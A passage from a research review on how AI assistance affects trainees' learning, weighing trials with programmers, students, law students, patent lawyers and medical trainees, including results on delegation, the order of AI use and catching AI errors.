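| Pattern | What they did | People | Quiz score | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI delegation | Asked the AI for all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Progressive AI reliance | Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
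| Iterative AI debugging | Repeatedly had the AI check or fix their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Generation-then-comprehension | Had the AI write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Hybrid code-explanation | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 65% | 22 |

The 12 people who delegated the coding or the debugging averaged 33%, weighting each pattern by its size. The 12 who asked for explanations or concepts averaged 69%, about the same as the group without AI. On these figures, asking for explanations preserved learning but did not add to it. The four people who relied on the AI for debugging were the slowest and scored the lowest.

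This table is a weak basis for advice because each group contains only two to seven people, and participants chose their own pattern. Someone who asks a good conceptual question about Trio may already know more about this kind of programming than someone who asks for the code. The 86% could reflect two able programmers. Anthropic says that the analysis does not establish that the patterns caused the scores.

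One smaller comparison suggests that thinking mattered more than time at the keyboard. Nine participants pasted the AI's code and nine retyped it by hand. Those who retyped it took longer but scored no better on the quiz.

The main result has limits too. The quiz came straight after the exercises, so it did not measure what people remembered a week later. Shen and Tamkin told participants to work as fast as they could and paid everyone the same $150, and nobody needed Trio for a job. Participants knew a quiz was coming, but the instructions still favoured delegation. The trial is therefore a poor guide to how patient learners with plenty of time would do, though perhaps a fair one for juniors working to a deadline.

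The participants were also not beginners. According to the paper, more than half had been coding for seven years or more and only four had three years' experience or less, although Anthropic describes them as mostly junior. People without AI scored higher at every level of experience. So the trial is good evidence that AI can stop competent programmers from learning a new tool, but much weaker evidence about never-skilling.

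### Coding agents

Shen and Tamkin expected coding agents to do more harm than their chat assistant, because an agent leaves the programmer less to do. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on 54 computer science students at two American colleges. The students had 50 minutes to build a web-based variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. Half had a GPT-4.1 agent that edited their files directly and let them accept or reject each change. The rest had a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write the program themselves.

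The students then answered 12 questions about their own code, including which functions it contained and how the page would behave if a line changed. Finally, everyone had 20 minutes to add features such as a reset button, with only the chatbot for help.

Students with the agent built better games in less time, but their understanding of the games was more than 0.8 standard deviations lower. When they had to extend the game, they did only slightly better than the other students, despite starting from better code. After adjusting for the quality of the starting code, Balepur and colleagues found that the agent users did worse.

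The agent also hid differences in skill. Among students with the chatbot, those who knew more about web programming built more accurate games. Prior knowledge made no difference to the games students built with the agent, though it still predicted which of those students understood the code.

Seven students approved the agent's changes one file at a time and scored 78% on the comprehension questions. Six let changes through by typing their next request and scored 62%. The careful reviewers also had stronger backgrounds, but still scored below the average for students who wrote their own code. This casts doubt on the idea that trainees can learn programming by supervising an agent.

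Both groups had AI, so the trial compares writing code with reviewing it and doesn't show what would happen without AI. It also measured how well students understood one program on one day, not whether they gained a lasting skill. Still, it is worrying that agent users preferred the agent even though they rated their own understanding lower than chatbot users rated theirs. One agent user reported, "I didn't have to think at all."

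### Complete beginners

The results for real novices are less alarming. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners*, Kazemitabaar, Chow and colleagues (2023) taught Python over three weeks to 69 children aged 10 to 17 who had never written text-based code. They paired the children by their scores on a test of Scratch, a language for programming by joining blocks, and randomly gave one child in each pair access to Codex, an early OpenAI model that turned plain English into code.

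In each of the 45 exercises, the children first wrote a short program, with Codex if they had it, and then had to modify a working version of that program without AI. Children with Codex scored 80% on the writing tasks, compared with 44% for the others, and took a little over half as long. On the modifying tasks they scored 66%, compared with 58%, a difference that could be due to chance. The two groups also did about equally well on tests without AI one day and one week after the training.

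Those children submitted Codex's code unchanged on about half the tasks where they used it. They may still have escaped harm because the second part of each exercise made them work out what the code did and change it on their own. The trial did not test this, since both groups did the modifying tasks. Human instructors also marked every program and sent back incorrect ones with comments, so the AI was only one source of help. Of the 90 children who started, 21 dropped out, which weakens the comparison somewhat.

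Lehmann and colleagues removed most of those supports. In two laboratory experiments at a German university, they gave students 45 minutes to work through a Python course of 24 short lessons, each with an exercise. Nearly all the students were beginners. Some had ChatGPT during the lessons, and everyone took a 20-question test before and after the lessons, without ChatGPT.

| | Students | Average improvement with ChatGPT | Average improvement without |
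|---|---|---|---|
| Copy and paste blocked | 107 | 5.4 questions | 4.8 questions |
| Copy and paste available | 69 | 5.0 questions | 4.2 questions |

Neither difference was statistically significant. During the first experiment, the researchers noticed that the laboratory's computers blocked copying and pasting, so they ran a second experiment with it enabled. Students then sent ChatGPT more messages (7.7 on average instead of 4.5). Nearly all of the extra messages asked for solutions, and requests for explanations did not increase. Students sent 42% of those requests for solutions without having tried the exercise.

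When they could copy and paste, students with ChatGPT completed about 1.7 more exercises. But they answered 1.4 fewer questions on the final test than students who had completed the same number of exercises without being able to paste. Lehmann and colleagues interpret this as students covering more topics but understanding each one less. Part of this pattern may come from how exercises were counted. An exercise that ChatGPT solved still counts as covered, so students who paste answers will almost inevitably seem to have learned less per exercise. The simpler conclusion is that a small obstacle, such as disabling copy and paste, changes what learners ask for, though it did not clearly change how much they learned in total.

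Students with ChatGPT also overestimated their progress. On a five-point scale, they rated their learning about a third of a point higher than students without it who had improved by the same amount. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, by contrast, developers with AI reported learning less than those without it, and some said they had been lazy. Perhaps experienced programmers can tell when they have skipped something, while beginners lack a standard to compare themselves with.

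Lehmann and colleagues report clearer harm from a field study of 113 students in two Dutch graduate courses. They compared each student's homework code with code that ChatGPT wrote for the same question, and used ChatGPT's outages as a natural experiment, since students working during an outage could not use it. Submitting a copy of ChatGPT's answer lowered a student's grade on each later question by about 0.06, on a scale from 0 to 1. The direction of this result is more believable than its size, because the drop is surprisingly large given an average grade of 0.95 and would soon add up to more marks than students actually lost.

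### The average across programming studies

*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten studies of learning to program, with 1,069 participants from school to university. On average, students who had AI while learning scored slightly higher in the exam, by 0.14 standard deviations (Hedges' g). The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.18 to 0.47, so the true average effect could be a small loss, zero or a moderate gain.

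In three of the ten studies, however, the AI group could also use AI in the exam, and they did much better than the comparison group, by 0.76 standard deviations. In the seven studies that barred AI from the exam, the effect was −0.06, with an interval from −0.36 to 0.24. Only these seven studies measured unassisted performance, and they give no sign of an average benefit.

It does not show that AI makes no difference, either. Maier and colleagues estimate that the true effect varies between studies with a standard deviation of about 0.5. A course one standard deviation above the average would then gain 0.64, and one equally far below would lose 0.36. Both effects would matter a great deal to students, but they cannot be seen in the average. The analysis could not explain most of this variation. The kind of AI tool, the length of the course and the students' level of education made no detectable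 difference, but ten studies are too few to rule one out. Most of the ten were not proper randomised experiments, and the search for studies ended in December 2025, before the trials by Shen and Tamkin and by Balepur and colleagues appeared.

### Students who learned more with a chatbot

The best evidence of a benefit comes from outside programming. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write a 500-word essay on it. A randomly chosen half could use ChatGPT or any other AI however they liked. Everyone then took a short test without AI.

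Students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the control group's 56.3%, a gain of 0.28 standard deviations. On an unannounced test a week later, they were still ahead by 3.9 points, or 0.21 standard deviations. They also wrote somewhat better essays that day, without AI.

There are reasons for some caution about these gains. More students in the AI group broke the rules of the first test, and excluding those who admitted it reduces the immediate gain to 0.15. Nobody broke the rules a week later, but by then the advantage was only marginally significant (p = 0.068). The students were also academically strong and mostly used to AI already. Still, the result is evidence against a general claim that unrestricted chatbots harm learning.

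Contractor and Reyes explain it with a simple model of how hard a student works at two activities: research, which includes finding and reading sources, and writing. The student learns something from each, and the writing also makes the essay better. An AI can act as a tutor, so the student learns more from each minute of research and has reason to do more of it. But if the AI writes the essay, the student's own work no longer improves it, so the student puts less effort into both research and writing. Whether AI helps overall depends on which effect is larger.

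The model predicts that students who delegate will hand in good essays but lose that advantage when they no longer have AI. Among the students who used AI, 61% only worked with it, mainly by asking for explanations, 27% also had it do some of the writing, and 9% only delegated the work to it. The full delegators' first essays were 1.5 standard deviations better than the control group's, but a week later, without AI, their essays were slightly worse than the control group's. Students who had asked for explanations kept most of their advantage on the test. These results match the prediction, but there were probably only six or seven full delegators, and like Shen and Tamkin's developers, the students chose their own way of working.

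### Why the results differ

Whether learners delegate work to the AI or ask it questions explains part of the disagreement, and the evidence for this includes experiments as well as comparisons of learners who chose how to use it. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that steered learners towards one way of using the same AI, for instance by withholding answers or requiring notes. In four of them, steering learners away from delegation raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. One of these four, Bastani and colleagues' comparison of GPT Tutor with GPT Base, showed a gain of 0.18. In the other two, a tutor with built-in scaffolding did no better than ordinary ChatGPT, and written advice led learners to paste in fewer questions but did not improve their exam scores. Telling trainees to use AI responsibly may therefore achieve less than building restrictions into the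 software, or making novice coders explain AI-written code before they can use it.

Study time also matters. The Middlebury students spent nearly all of their 35 minutes on the task whether or not they had AI, so any time it saved them on writing went into reading. At home, a student who finishes early can stop. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) looked for a drop in study time in ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require manipulating a graph on screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. No corresponding gap appeared in supervised tests.

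In supervised tests, students' odds of answering word problems correctly also fell by 25% relative to graph problems, which would take a student from 60% right to about 53%. The link between rushing and forgetting is indirect, because the records do not show who used AI, and the study times and test answers come from separate datasets. The confidence interval for the fall in test performance also almost reaches zero. But if the link is real, a trial that fixes study time will make AI look better for learning than it is in ordinary homework.

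The learner's goal may matter too. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn, and rewarded good test answers with lottery tickets. Lehmann and colleagues paid one euro for each correct answer on the final test. Neither comparison showed harm on average. Shen and Tamkin asked participants to work fast, and Balepur and colleagues asked for a working game without mentioning that questions would follow. Both studies found harm. These trials differ in many other ways, so the pattern is only suggestive, but it would be easy to test in one trial by asking half the participants to focus on learning and the other half to focus on finishing the task.

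The effect on learning also depends on which part of the work the AI takes over. At Middlebury it took over some of the writing, and the tests covered blockchain or gene editing, which students learn about mainly by reading. In the Trio trial it took over the errors, and the quiz covered debugging, which people learn mainly by making errors. The same tool could therefore help a trainee with one skill while harming another. An AI that searches documents for a junior lawyer might leave more time to think about the dispute, but also prevent the junior from learning to recognize a revealing document.

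Beginners may be the least able to use an unrestricted chatbot well. When Lehmann and colleagues split their students by prior knowledge, ChatGPT helped the stronger half but reduced how well the weaker half understood each topic. Similarly, Kazemitabaar and colleagues found that children who had done well on the Scratch test remembered more a week later if they had trained with Codex. This may still fit the expertise reversal effect, in which beginners gain the most from help, because a beginner with a chatbot can skip studying its answers or may not know enough to ask a useful question. Both findings come from dividing small samples after the fact. If they hold up, beginners should have explanations from the first day but an AI that writes the whole answer only later.

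## AI before or after the trainee's own analysis: trials with lawyers and learners

On a single task, a trainee can consult an AI before doing any analysis, after a first attempt, or only to revise a finished draft. Guidance for medical students is to think first, and research on productive failure supports this for learners who know enough to make a sensible attempt. But in a trial with law students, those who used AI first went on to do better work without it.

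### The Minnesota trial

Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz, professors at the University of Minnesota Law School, published the trial in April 2026 as *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning*. About 100 second- and third-year students played junior lawyers answering a partner's emailed questions about restrictions that stay attached to personal property when its owner sells it, an unfamiliar area of law. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, which quotes the paper at length, describes the four tasks.

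| Task | Time limit | AI-first group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a memo stating the legal rule, using five sources | 75 minutes | Gemini 2.5 Pro | No AI |
| Answer six closed-book multiple-choice questions | 10 minutes | No AI | No AI |
| Write a second memo applying the rule to a client's situation | 60 minutes | No AI | No AI |
| Revise the second memo | 20 minutes | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro |

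The professors randomly assigned students to the two groups and taught the AI-first group how to use Gemini, a Google language model. Schwarcz explains in *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, an American Arbitration Association podcast interview, that these students uploaded the sources and asked for a synthesis of the rule. They then had to read the sources themselves, check the AI's output against them, and ask about anything unclear or thin. This is much closer to studying a worked example than to pasting in an answer.

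Even so, the professors predicted that the AI-first group would write better first memos but do worse on the second, because those students would not have absorbed the law.

As expected, the students who used AI wrote much better first memos. University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights* puts the improvement at 50% to 70%, and the students with AI also finished sooner. *The evidence underneath* (2026), an unsigned synthesis of research on AI in education, reports a very large effect of 1.20 standard deviations. Both groups averaged about 3.9 out of 6 on the closed-book questions. On the second memo, which everyone wrote without AI, the AI-first group scored 24% higher, the opposite of what the professors had predicted.

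### Better understanding or better notes

Schwarcz believes that AI helped the students understand the law, and that this understanding carried over to the second memo. Once the professors controlled for the quality of the first memo, the AI-first group no longer had an advantage on the second.

The AI-first group may have had better notes, which would explain that result just as well. Students kept their own first memo while they wrote the second. Suppose the rule has an exception for buyers who knew nothing of the restriction. A student whose first memo lists the exception can look it up and apply it to the client, even after forgetting it, but a student who missed it the first time won't find it in the memo.

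The closed-book scores fit this second explanation better. If the AI-first students had understood the rule better, they should have scored higher when they could not consult anything, but they did not. A six-question test could easily miss a modest difference, and multiple-choice questions may not test what a student needs to argue a client's case. Still, the scores are hard to reconcile with Schwarcz's remark, in Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*, that using AI well "can also make you a better lawyer". A safer conclusion is that early AI use did not detectably harm comprehension and left students with notes that were still useful an hour later.

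Good notes are a real benefit, since lawyers may keep theirs. But because the notes contained some of the AI's work, the second memo was not a pure measure of unassisted performance. Researchers could separate the two explanations by taking the first memos away or by giving everyone the same one.

The comparison group also limits what the trial can show about order. Those students wrote their first memo alone, and afterward nobody showed them a better synthesis or told them what they had missed. Advocates of trying first recommend an attempt followed by an explanation, but nobody in the trial worked that way. The trial therefore shows that using AI first can be better than getting no help, but not whether it is better than using AI after a first attempt.

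The time limit may also have mattered. A reader commenting on the Leiter Reports blog post *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026) objected that students without AI could not fully absorb the sources and write a memo in 75 minutes. Schwarcz replied that the sources were 12 pages long, with fewer than 5,000 words, that the memo needed only about 750 words, and that the professors had tested the time limit beforehand. Students without AI used 69 minutes on average. Schwarcz took this as a sign that they had enough time, but it could equally mean that many of them reached the limit. With a whole afternoon, they might have written better notes and closed some of the gap. Schwarcz also pointed out that lawyers often work under tight deadlines, so a benefit that depends on time pressure would still matter in practice.

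Schwarcz acknowledges that the set-up was artificial, since a real partner does not usually supply the sources or split the assignment into stages. Schwarcz thinks the split may be one reason the AI-first group did well, because AI helped with one well-defined part and the students had to do the next part themselves. A junior lawyer who asked AI for both memos at once would have skipped the application, which requires most of the legal judgment.

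### AI as the last step

The professors had expected revision with AI to improve everyone's second memo, and weak memos most of all. According to *The evidence underneath*, weak memos did improve, by up to about two points, but strong ones got worse by up to about eight.

Schwarcz suspects fatigue, since students had been working for nearly three hours and had 20 minutes left. When an AI rewrites a careful paragraph, it may replace a precise word with a vaguer one, and the writer may not notice because they already know what they meant. Students who had thought hard about the client's position therefore had more to lose from a quick AI revision.

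Part of the pattern could also be regression to the mean. Any grade includes some luck, so the highest-graded memos would tend to score lower if regraded, and the lowest-graded would tend to score higher, even without any changes. A group that revised without AI would have shown how much of the change was due to regression, but everyone had Gemini at that stage. The finding is a good reason to check AI revisions closely, but it is weak evidence of how much damage they do.

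Earlier trials had similar results when students used AI throughout a task. *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis* (Choi and Schwarcz, 2023) found that GPT-4 helped law students with simple multiple-choice exam questions but not with complex essays, and that its effect depended heavily on how skilled the student already was. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz) found that GPT-4 made students much faster at realistic legal tasks but improved quality only slightly and unevenly, with the largest gains among the least skilled.

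Newer tools did better. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's o1-preview, which works through a problem before answering, and Vincent AI, which bases its answers on legal sources it retrieves. The participants were 127 students at Minnesota and Michigan, according to Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*. Both tools improved the quality of the students' work, and productivity rose by 50% to 130% on five of the six tasks. Schwarcz says in the podcast that the strongest students also benefited. The strongest participants' losses in the later trial may therefore be due more to hurried revision than to a weak model.

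These earlier trials measured how well students performed with AI assistance, so they cannot show whether the students learned anything. None of them tested whether it would be better for a trainee revising a draft to ask the AI for objections than for a new version. With objections, the trainee would still have to decide what to change.

### First-year students and experienced lawyers

Everyone in the Minnesota trial had finished the first year of law school, when students learn to read cases and work out a rule from them. Schwarcz bans AI for first-year students and gives their exams on paper or on locked computers without access to it. They need to learn to spot ambiguous language, test a rule against hypothetical cases and argue the other side, and Schwarcz thinks learning these skills while using AI is risky. Schwarcz would start teaching students to use AI in the second and third years.

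Schwarcz admits having no data for this view, but it is consistent with the trial. The AI-first students could check Gemini's synthesis because they already knew how to produce one. A first-year student who started with the same synthesis would miss practice in the skill the year is meant to teach, and might not notice the synthesis's errors.

Schwarcz also expects senior lawyers to lose less skill than juniors by using AI, and to get more from it because they spend much of their day judging other people's drafts. In the podcast, however, Schwarcz was unsure whether they would also do better once the AI was gone.

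*Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-month trial with patent lawyers. Of the 133 lawyers at 11 American firms who took part, 91 completed the full programme, according to Nordqvist (2026) in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*. The economist David Autor of MIT ran the trial with six researchers from Google, which paid for it and supplied the tool.

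Autor (2025) registered the plan for *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* as the trial began. A computer would assign about two-thirds of the lawyers to the AI group, which received training and could use the tool in everyday work as well as in the test tasks. For each drafting test, lawyers got an inventor's notes, drawings and a main claim, the sentence that defines what the patent protects. They wrote five to eight narrower claims and a detailed description of the invention. They also corrected, or "redlined", two existing drafts. Experts who did not know which lawyers had used AI graded the work for legal strength, technical accuracy, clarity and other qualities.

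Lawyers with AI wrote better drafts than lawyers without it, by 0.34 standard deviations after 10 days and 0.38 after 90. *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), a Korean summary of the trial, adds that the improvement was larger for juniors, defined as lawyers with less than seven years' experience. On day 90, everyone redlined drafts without AI. Seniors who had used AI for the three months scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than other seniors. Juniors who had used it did no better on average than other juniors, though their scores varied more.

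So juniors gained the most while they had the AI but showed no average gain without it. In *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Autor draws a lesson from this: "Young professionals need to beware of the illusion of competence". A junior whose drafts improve within ten days could easily mistake the AI's contribution for their own skill.

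The trial provides little evidence about juniors, however. Only 24 of them took the unaided test, and seven of those had worked without AI. With groups that small, an estimate of zero would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.9 to +0.9 standard deviations. The trial could therefore have missed a gain as large as the seniors', or an equally large loss. The wider spread might mean that AI helped some juniors and held others back, but a few unusual scores could also produce it. About a third of the lawyers did not finish the programme, which could have distorted the results for seniors too if busy or dissatisfied lawyers dropped out of one group more than the other.

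The result for seniors still matters because it is a rare sign that months of work with AI can improve how well a professional works without it. A likely reason is that drafting with AI involves a lot of reviewing, which is the skill the redlining test measured. Seniors also know enough to recognise a weak claim in an AI's draft, whereas juniors may accept the claim and learn nothing from it.

This may not contradict the expertise reversal effect, in which help benefits beginners most, because a draft for review is a different kind of help from a worked example. The draft gives no reasons for the breadth of each claim, so the reader has to supply them. If that is the explanation, juniors might gain more from a tool that explained its choices, or from a senior lawyer who went through the AI's drafts with them.

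### What happens when the AI disappears

The patent lawyers had three months with their tool, but Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) looked for an effect after about ten minutes. Their paper, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, reports three online experiments with 1,222 people in total, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension.

In the first experiment, people solved 12 fraction problems, from simple subtractions to problems with three steps. A randomly chosen group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with each problem and its solution, so they could get the solution just by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone solved three more problems alone. The group that had used AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the other group solved 74% and skipped 11%. Because wrong answers carried no penalty, Liu and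 colleagues treat skipping as a sign of giving up.

Some of that gap came from a flaw that Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but anyone with AI could meet that minimum by asking it for answers. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, so more people who were bad at fractions stayed in the AI group.

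The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone on three easy problems before the AI appeared. Among the 585 people who remained, the AI group then solved 71% of the final problems and the others 77%, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. The AI group skipped 10% and the others 7%, a difference that could be due to chance. With the better design, the loss of accuracy was still present but less than half as large as in the first experiment, and the evidence that AI makes people give up was much weaker. Liu and colleagues report both effects again for reading comprehension.

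The way people used the AI seemed to matter, as it did in Shen and Tamkin's trial with programmers.

| What people in the second experiment said they did | People | Solved without AI | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly got answers from the AI | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| Got hints or clarifications | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Did not use the AI | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Had no AI (comparison group) | 277 | 77% | 7% |

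The table is only limited evidence that hints are harmless and answers harmful, because the groups probably differed from the start. People who ignored the AI (third row) had no more help than the comparison group, yet they solved 12 percentage points more of the problems. They were presumably keener or better at fractions to begin with, although this hadn't shown in their results on the three easy problems. The people who asked for answers may have been less keen or worse at fractions.

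The experiment also bears on whether learners should see a solution before or after their own attempt. Whenever anyone entered a wrong answer, the correct solution appeared on the screen. People without AI therefore made an attempt first and saw the solution after a mistake, while most of those with AI could see it before trying. The six-point gap partly reflects this difference between seeing a solution after an attempt and seeing one instead of making an attempt.

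The study's participants were adults doing school arithmetic for a flat fee of a few dollars, so they gained nothing from a right answer. They were mostly practising something they had learned years before, and they were tested within minutes. A resident who loses access to AI during a night shift has far stronger reasons to keep trying.

### Trials that vary the order

In *Math Education with Large Language Models*, Kumar and colleagues randomly assigned about 1,200 adults to attempt practice mathematics problems either before or after seeing the answer. Within each group, some people got only the answer, while others also got an explanation written by GPT-4. Everyone then took a test on new problems.

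Explanations helped whether people read them before or after trying the problem, but they helped most afterward. This supports having trainees try a problem first, but it also shows that an explanation beforehand need not do harm. Contractor and Reyes note that participants read explanations the researchers had generated in advance with a tutoring prompt. Participants could not ask the AI to do anything else, so the experiment removed the temptation that seems to cause most of the problems with ordinary chatbots.

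Software can impose the same order. Contractor and Reyes describe a mathematics platform, tested by Kim and colleagues in 2025, on which the AI tutors students only after they have attempted the problem. This rule is easy to enforce, but students can get round it by typing any number. A medical school or law firm that adopted it would need to ask for something harder to fake, such as a ranked list of diagnoses with a reason for each. To find out whether the delay itself helps, researchers would have to compare such a platform with one that offers the same tutoring from the start. A comparison with no AI would test the combined effect of the tutoring and the delay.

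A small experiment on essay writing points the same way as Kumar's. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Kosmyna and colleagues had 54 people write essays over three sessions with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools. *The evidence underneath* reports that 18 of them returned for a fourth, in which ChatGPT users wrote unaided and unaided writers used ChatGPT. Those who had begun unaided remembered more of their work. With only 18 people, this is at most a hint, and better recall doesn't show that they wrote better essays.

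### When each order is favoured

Whether AI should come before or after the trainee's own analysis depends first on which part of the work the trainee is supposed to learn. Trainees can reasonably use AI for the steps before that part. For example, a junior lawyer may have to advise a client under a statute that nobody in the office has used. If the aim is to learn how to advise, the junior can ask an AI to synthesise the statute, check the synthesis against the text, and then work out the client's position without AI. The Minnesota students did this, with good results. But a first-year student who is still learning to read statutes needs to practise synthesising them, and using AI in the same way would take away that practice.

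Trying the problem before seeing the AI's answer makes more sense when the trainee already knows enough to have an opinion and the skill being learned is framing the problem, as with the resident's list of causes for chest pain. Writing such a list delays the AI's help by only a minute or two. Kumar's results support this order, though they come from mathematics problems.

Using AI last, as an editor, can fix a weak draft, but the trainee should keep the original and accept changes one at a time. Schwarcz's advice against using AI when tired or rushed is especially relevant at this stage, when the trainee has the least energy left to question the edits.

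These boundaries depend on seniority. An experienced lawyer can start from an AI draft on a familiar kind of patent and, if Autor and colleagues are right, may improve their judgment by correcting it. A junior who starts from the same draft will hand in better work that week, but so far there is no good evidence that the junior's judgment improves. A firm could easily check whether its juniors are improving by having them redline a draft without AI every few months, as the lawyers in Autor's study did on day 90.

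## What a trainee must know to catch the AI's errors

Professionals increasingly check work that an AI has done instead of doing it themselves. The evidence so far suggests that checking requires some of the skills that unaided practice builds, though perhaps not every skill that today's professionals learned. If trainees could learn to check work without first learning to do it, they would need little unaided practice and could use AI throughout their training.

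### What checking a diagnosis requires

In the earlier example, a resident's patient has chest pain, and the AI's list of possible causes omits a tear in the aorta. To catch the omission, the resident needs their own expectation of what the list should include. Here, they must already suspect a tear because the patient's blood pressure differs between his arms. They must then notice that the list does not match that expectation, and be confident enough to overrule a system that is usually right and order a scan.

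Trainees who fail at different points need different help. A trainee who never thought of a tear needs to learn more about chest pain, but one who thought of it and deferred to the AI needs practice in disagreeing with the AI and then finding out whether they were right.

A study of skin disease, published in Nature Medicine in August 2026, suggests that catching an AI's errors depends heavily on already having a diagnosis in mind. Orson Xu of Columbia University and colleagues showed AI predictions to nearly 800 people, sometimes with an explanation from a language model. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, these explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Primary care doctors' accuracy held steady even when the AI was wrong. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary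 based on user expertise*, Xu explains that a clinician "already has a diagnosis in mind", while a non-expert may use the explanation to form an opinion.

The laypeople only had to say whether a mole was cancerous, while the doctors had to list possible diseases, so the two groups are hard to compare. But medical students also deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did, and even the doctors deferred more when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own. So doctors need to be able to form their own expectation, and they need to form it before they see the AI's answer.

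### Beginners with nothing to compare

*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 111 medical students who had finished their foundational courses but not begun their main clinical rotations. The researchers randomly divided them into three equal groups, and everyone answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. One group had no explanations, another had correct AI-generated ones, and the third had misleading ones that often drew false conclusions from true premises. Solan (2026) gives the results in *Study*, a news report on the trial.

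| | No explanation | Correct explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 21% | 23% | 9% |
| Wrong answers that matched the misleading explanation | 25% | 30% | 70% |
| Average confidence (3-point scale) | 1.42 | 1.90 | 1.92 |

The students without explanations seem to have been guessing. If each question had five options, as is common in this kind of exam, guessers would get 20% right, and each wrong option would account for 25% of their wrong answers. The trial found almost exactly these figures. These students had no expectation of their own to compare with the AI's reasoning, so they could easily adopt one from a plausible argument.

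Teng and colleagues conclude that misleading explanations do more harm than correct ones do good. The harm is clear, but it is puzzling that correct explanations did not help. Students with misleading explanations chose the AI's wrong option on about 64% of all questions (70% of the 91% they got wrong), while those with correct explanations chose the right option on only 23%. Students who could not tell good reasoning from bad should have followed both about equally often. Perhaps the misleading explanations pointed more clearly to one option. Until someone explains the difference, the trial is weak evidence that correct explanations fail to help beginners, especially since beginners benefit from worked examples.

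Students given correct explanations were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, but students given misleading explanations were equally confident either way. This is also worrying because a resident on a night shift decides whether to wake the supervisor partly by how unsure they feel, and a fluent wrong answer can remove that feeling.

The misled group's AI was also wrong about every case, which real clinical AI rarely is. Teng and colleagues acknowledge that comparing wholly correct with wholly incorrect explanations may exaggerate the harm.

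### How much experience protects

Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, compared ten radiology residents in their first three years of training with ten in their fourth or fifth year who had completed a rotation in breast imaging. Each resident read 15 invented reports of breast scans, each with an AI's estimate of the risk of cancer, and recommended what to do next, such as a biopsy or a routine check a year later. Each case had two versions, one with a reasonable estimate and one with a badly wrong one, and each resident saw one of them at random.

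| Correct recommendations | Reasonable AI estimate | Wrong AI estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Early residents, all cases | 77% | 45% |
| Advanced residents, all cases | 91% | 89% |
| Early residents, cancers only | 92% | 48% |
| Advanced residents, cancers only | 88% | 96% |

The residents also rated their confidence in each estimate from 1 to 5. Advanced residents typically gave the reasonable estimates a 5 and the wrong ones a 1, while early residents typically gave the reasonable ones a 4 and the wrong ones a 3. The early residents seem to have sensed a problem with the wrong estimates, but not strongly enough to overrule the AI.

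With only 20 residents, the exact percentages mean little, but the difference between the groups is large. It could come from the breast rotation or from extra years of training. The study also had no cases without an AI estimate, so it can't show how much of the early residents' drop came from wrong estimates hurting them and how much from reasonable ones helping them.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which experience protected radiologists much less. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists'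 accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

One likely reason for the difference is trust. The residents in the newer study saw wrong estimates in about half their cases, at least 33 percentage points away from the reasonable ones, so an alert resident would soon have become suspicious. The radiologists had just seen ten good suggestions in a row, which is closer to daily work with a good system. Overruling an AI probably gets harder as the AI becomes more reliable.

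The mammogram results also show why supervisors can miss the problem. When the AI's suggestions were right, beginners and experts scored within three points of each other. A supervisor who saw only those cases could not tell which readers could catch an error.

### Learning the AI's errors

These experiments tested people while they could see the AI's advice. Researchers have to test people without the AI to find out whether they have learned its errors, which is called mis-skilling. Vicente and Matute (2026) did this in three experiments with non-clinicians, reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*.

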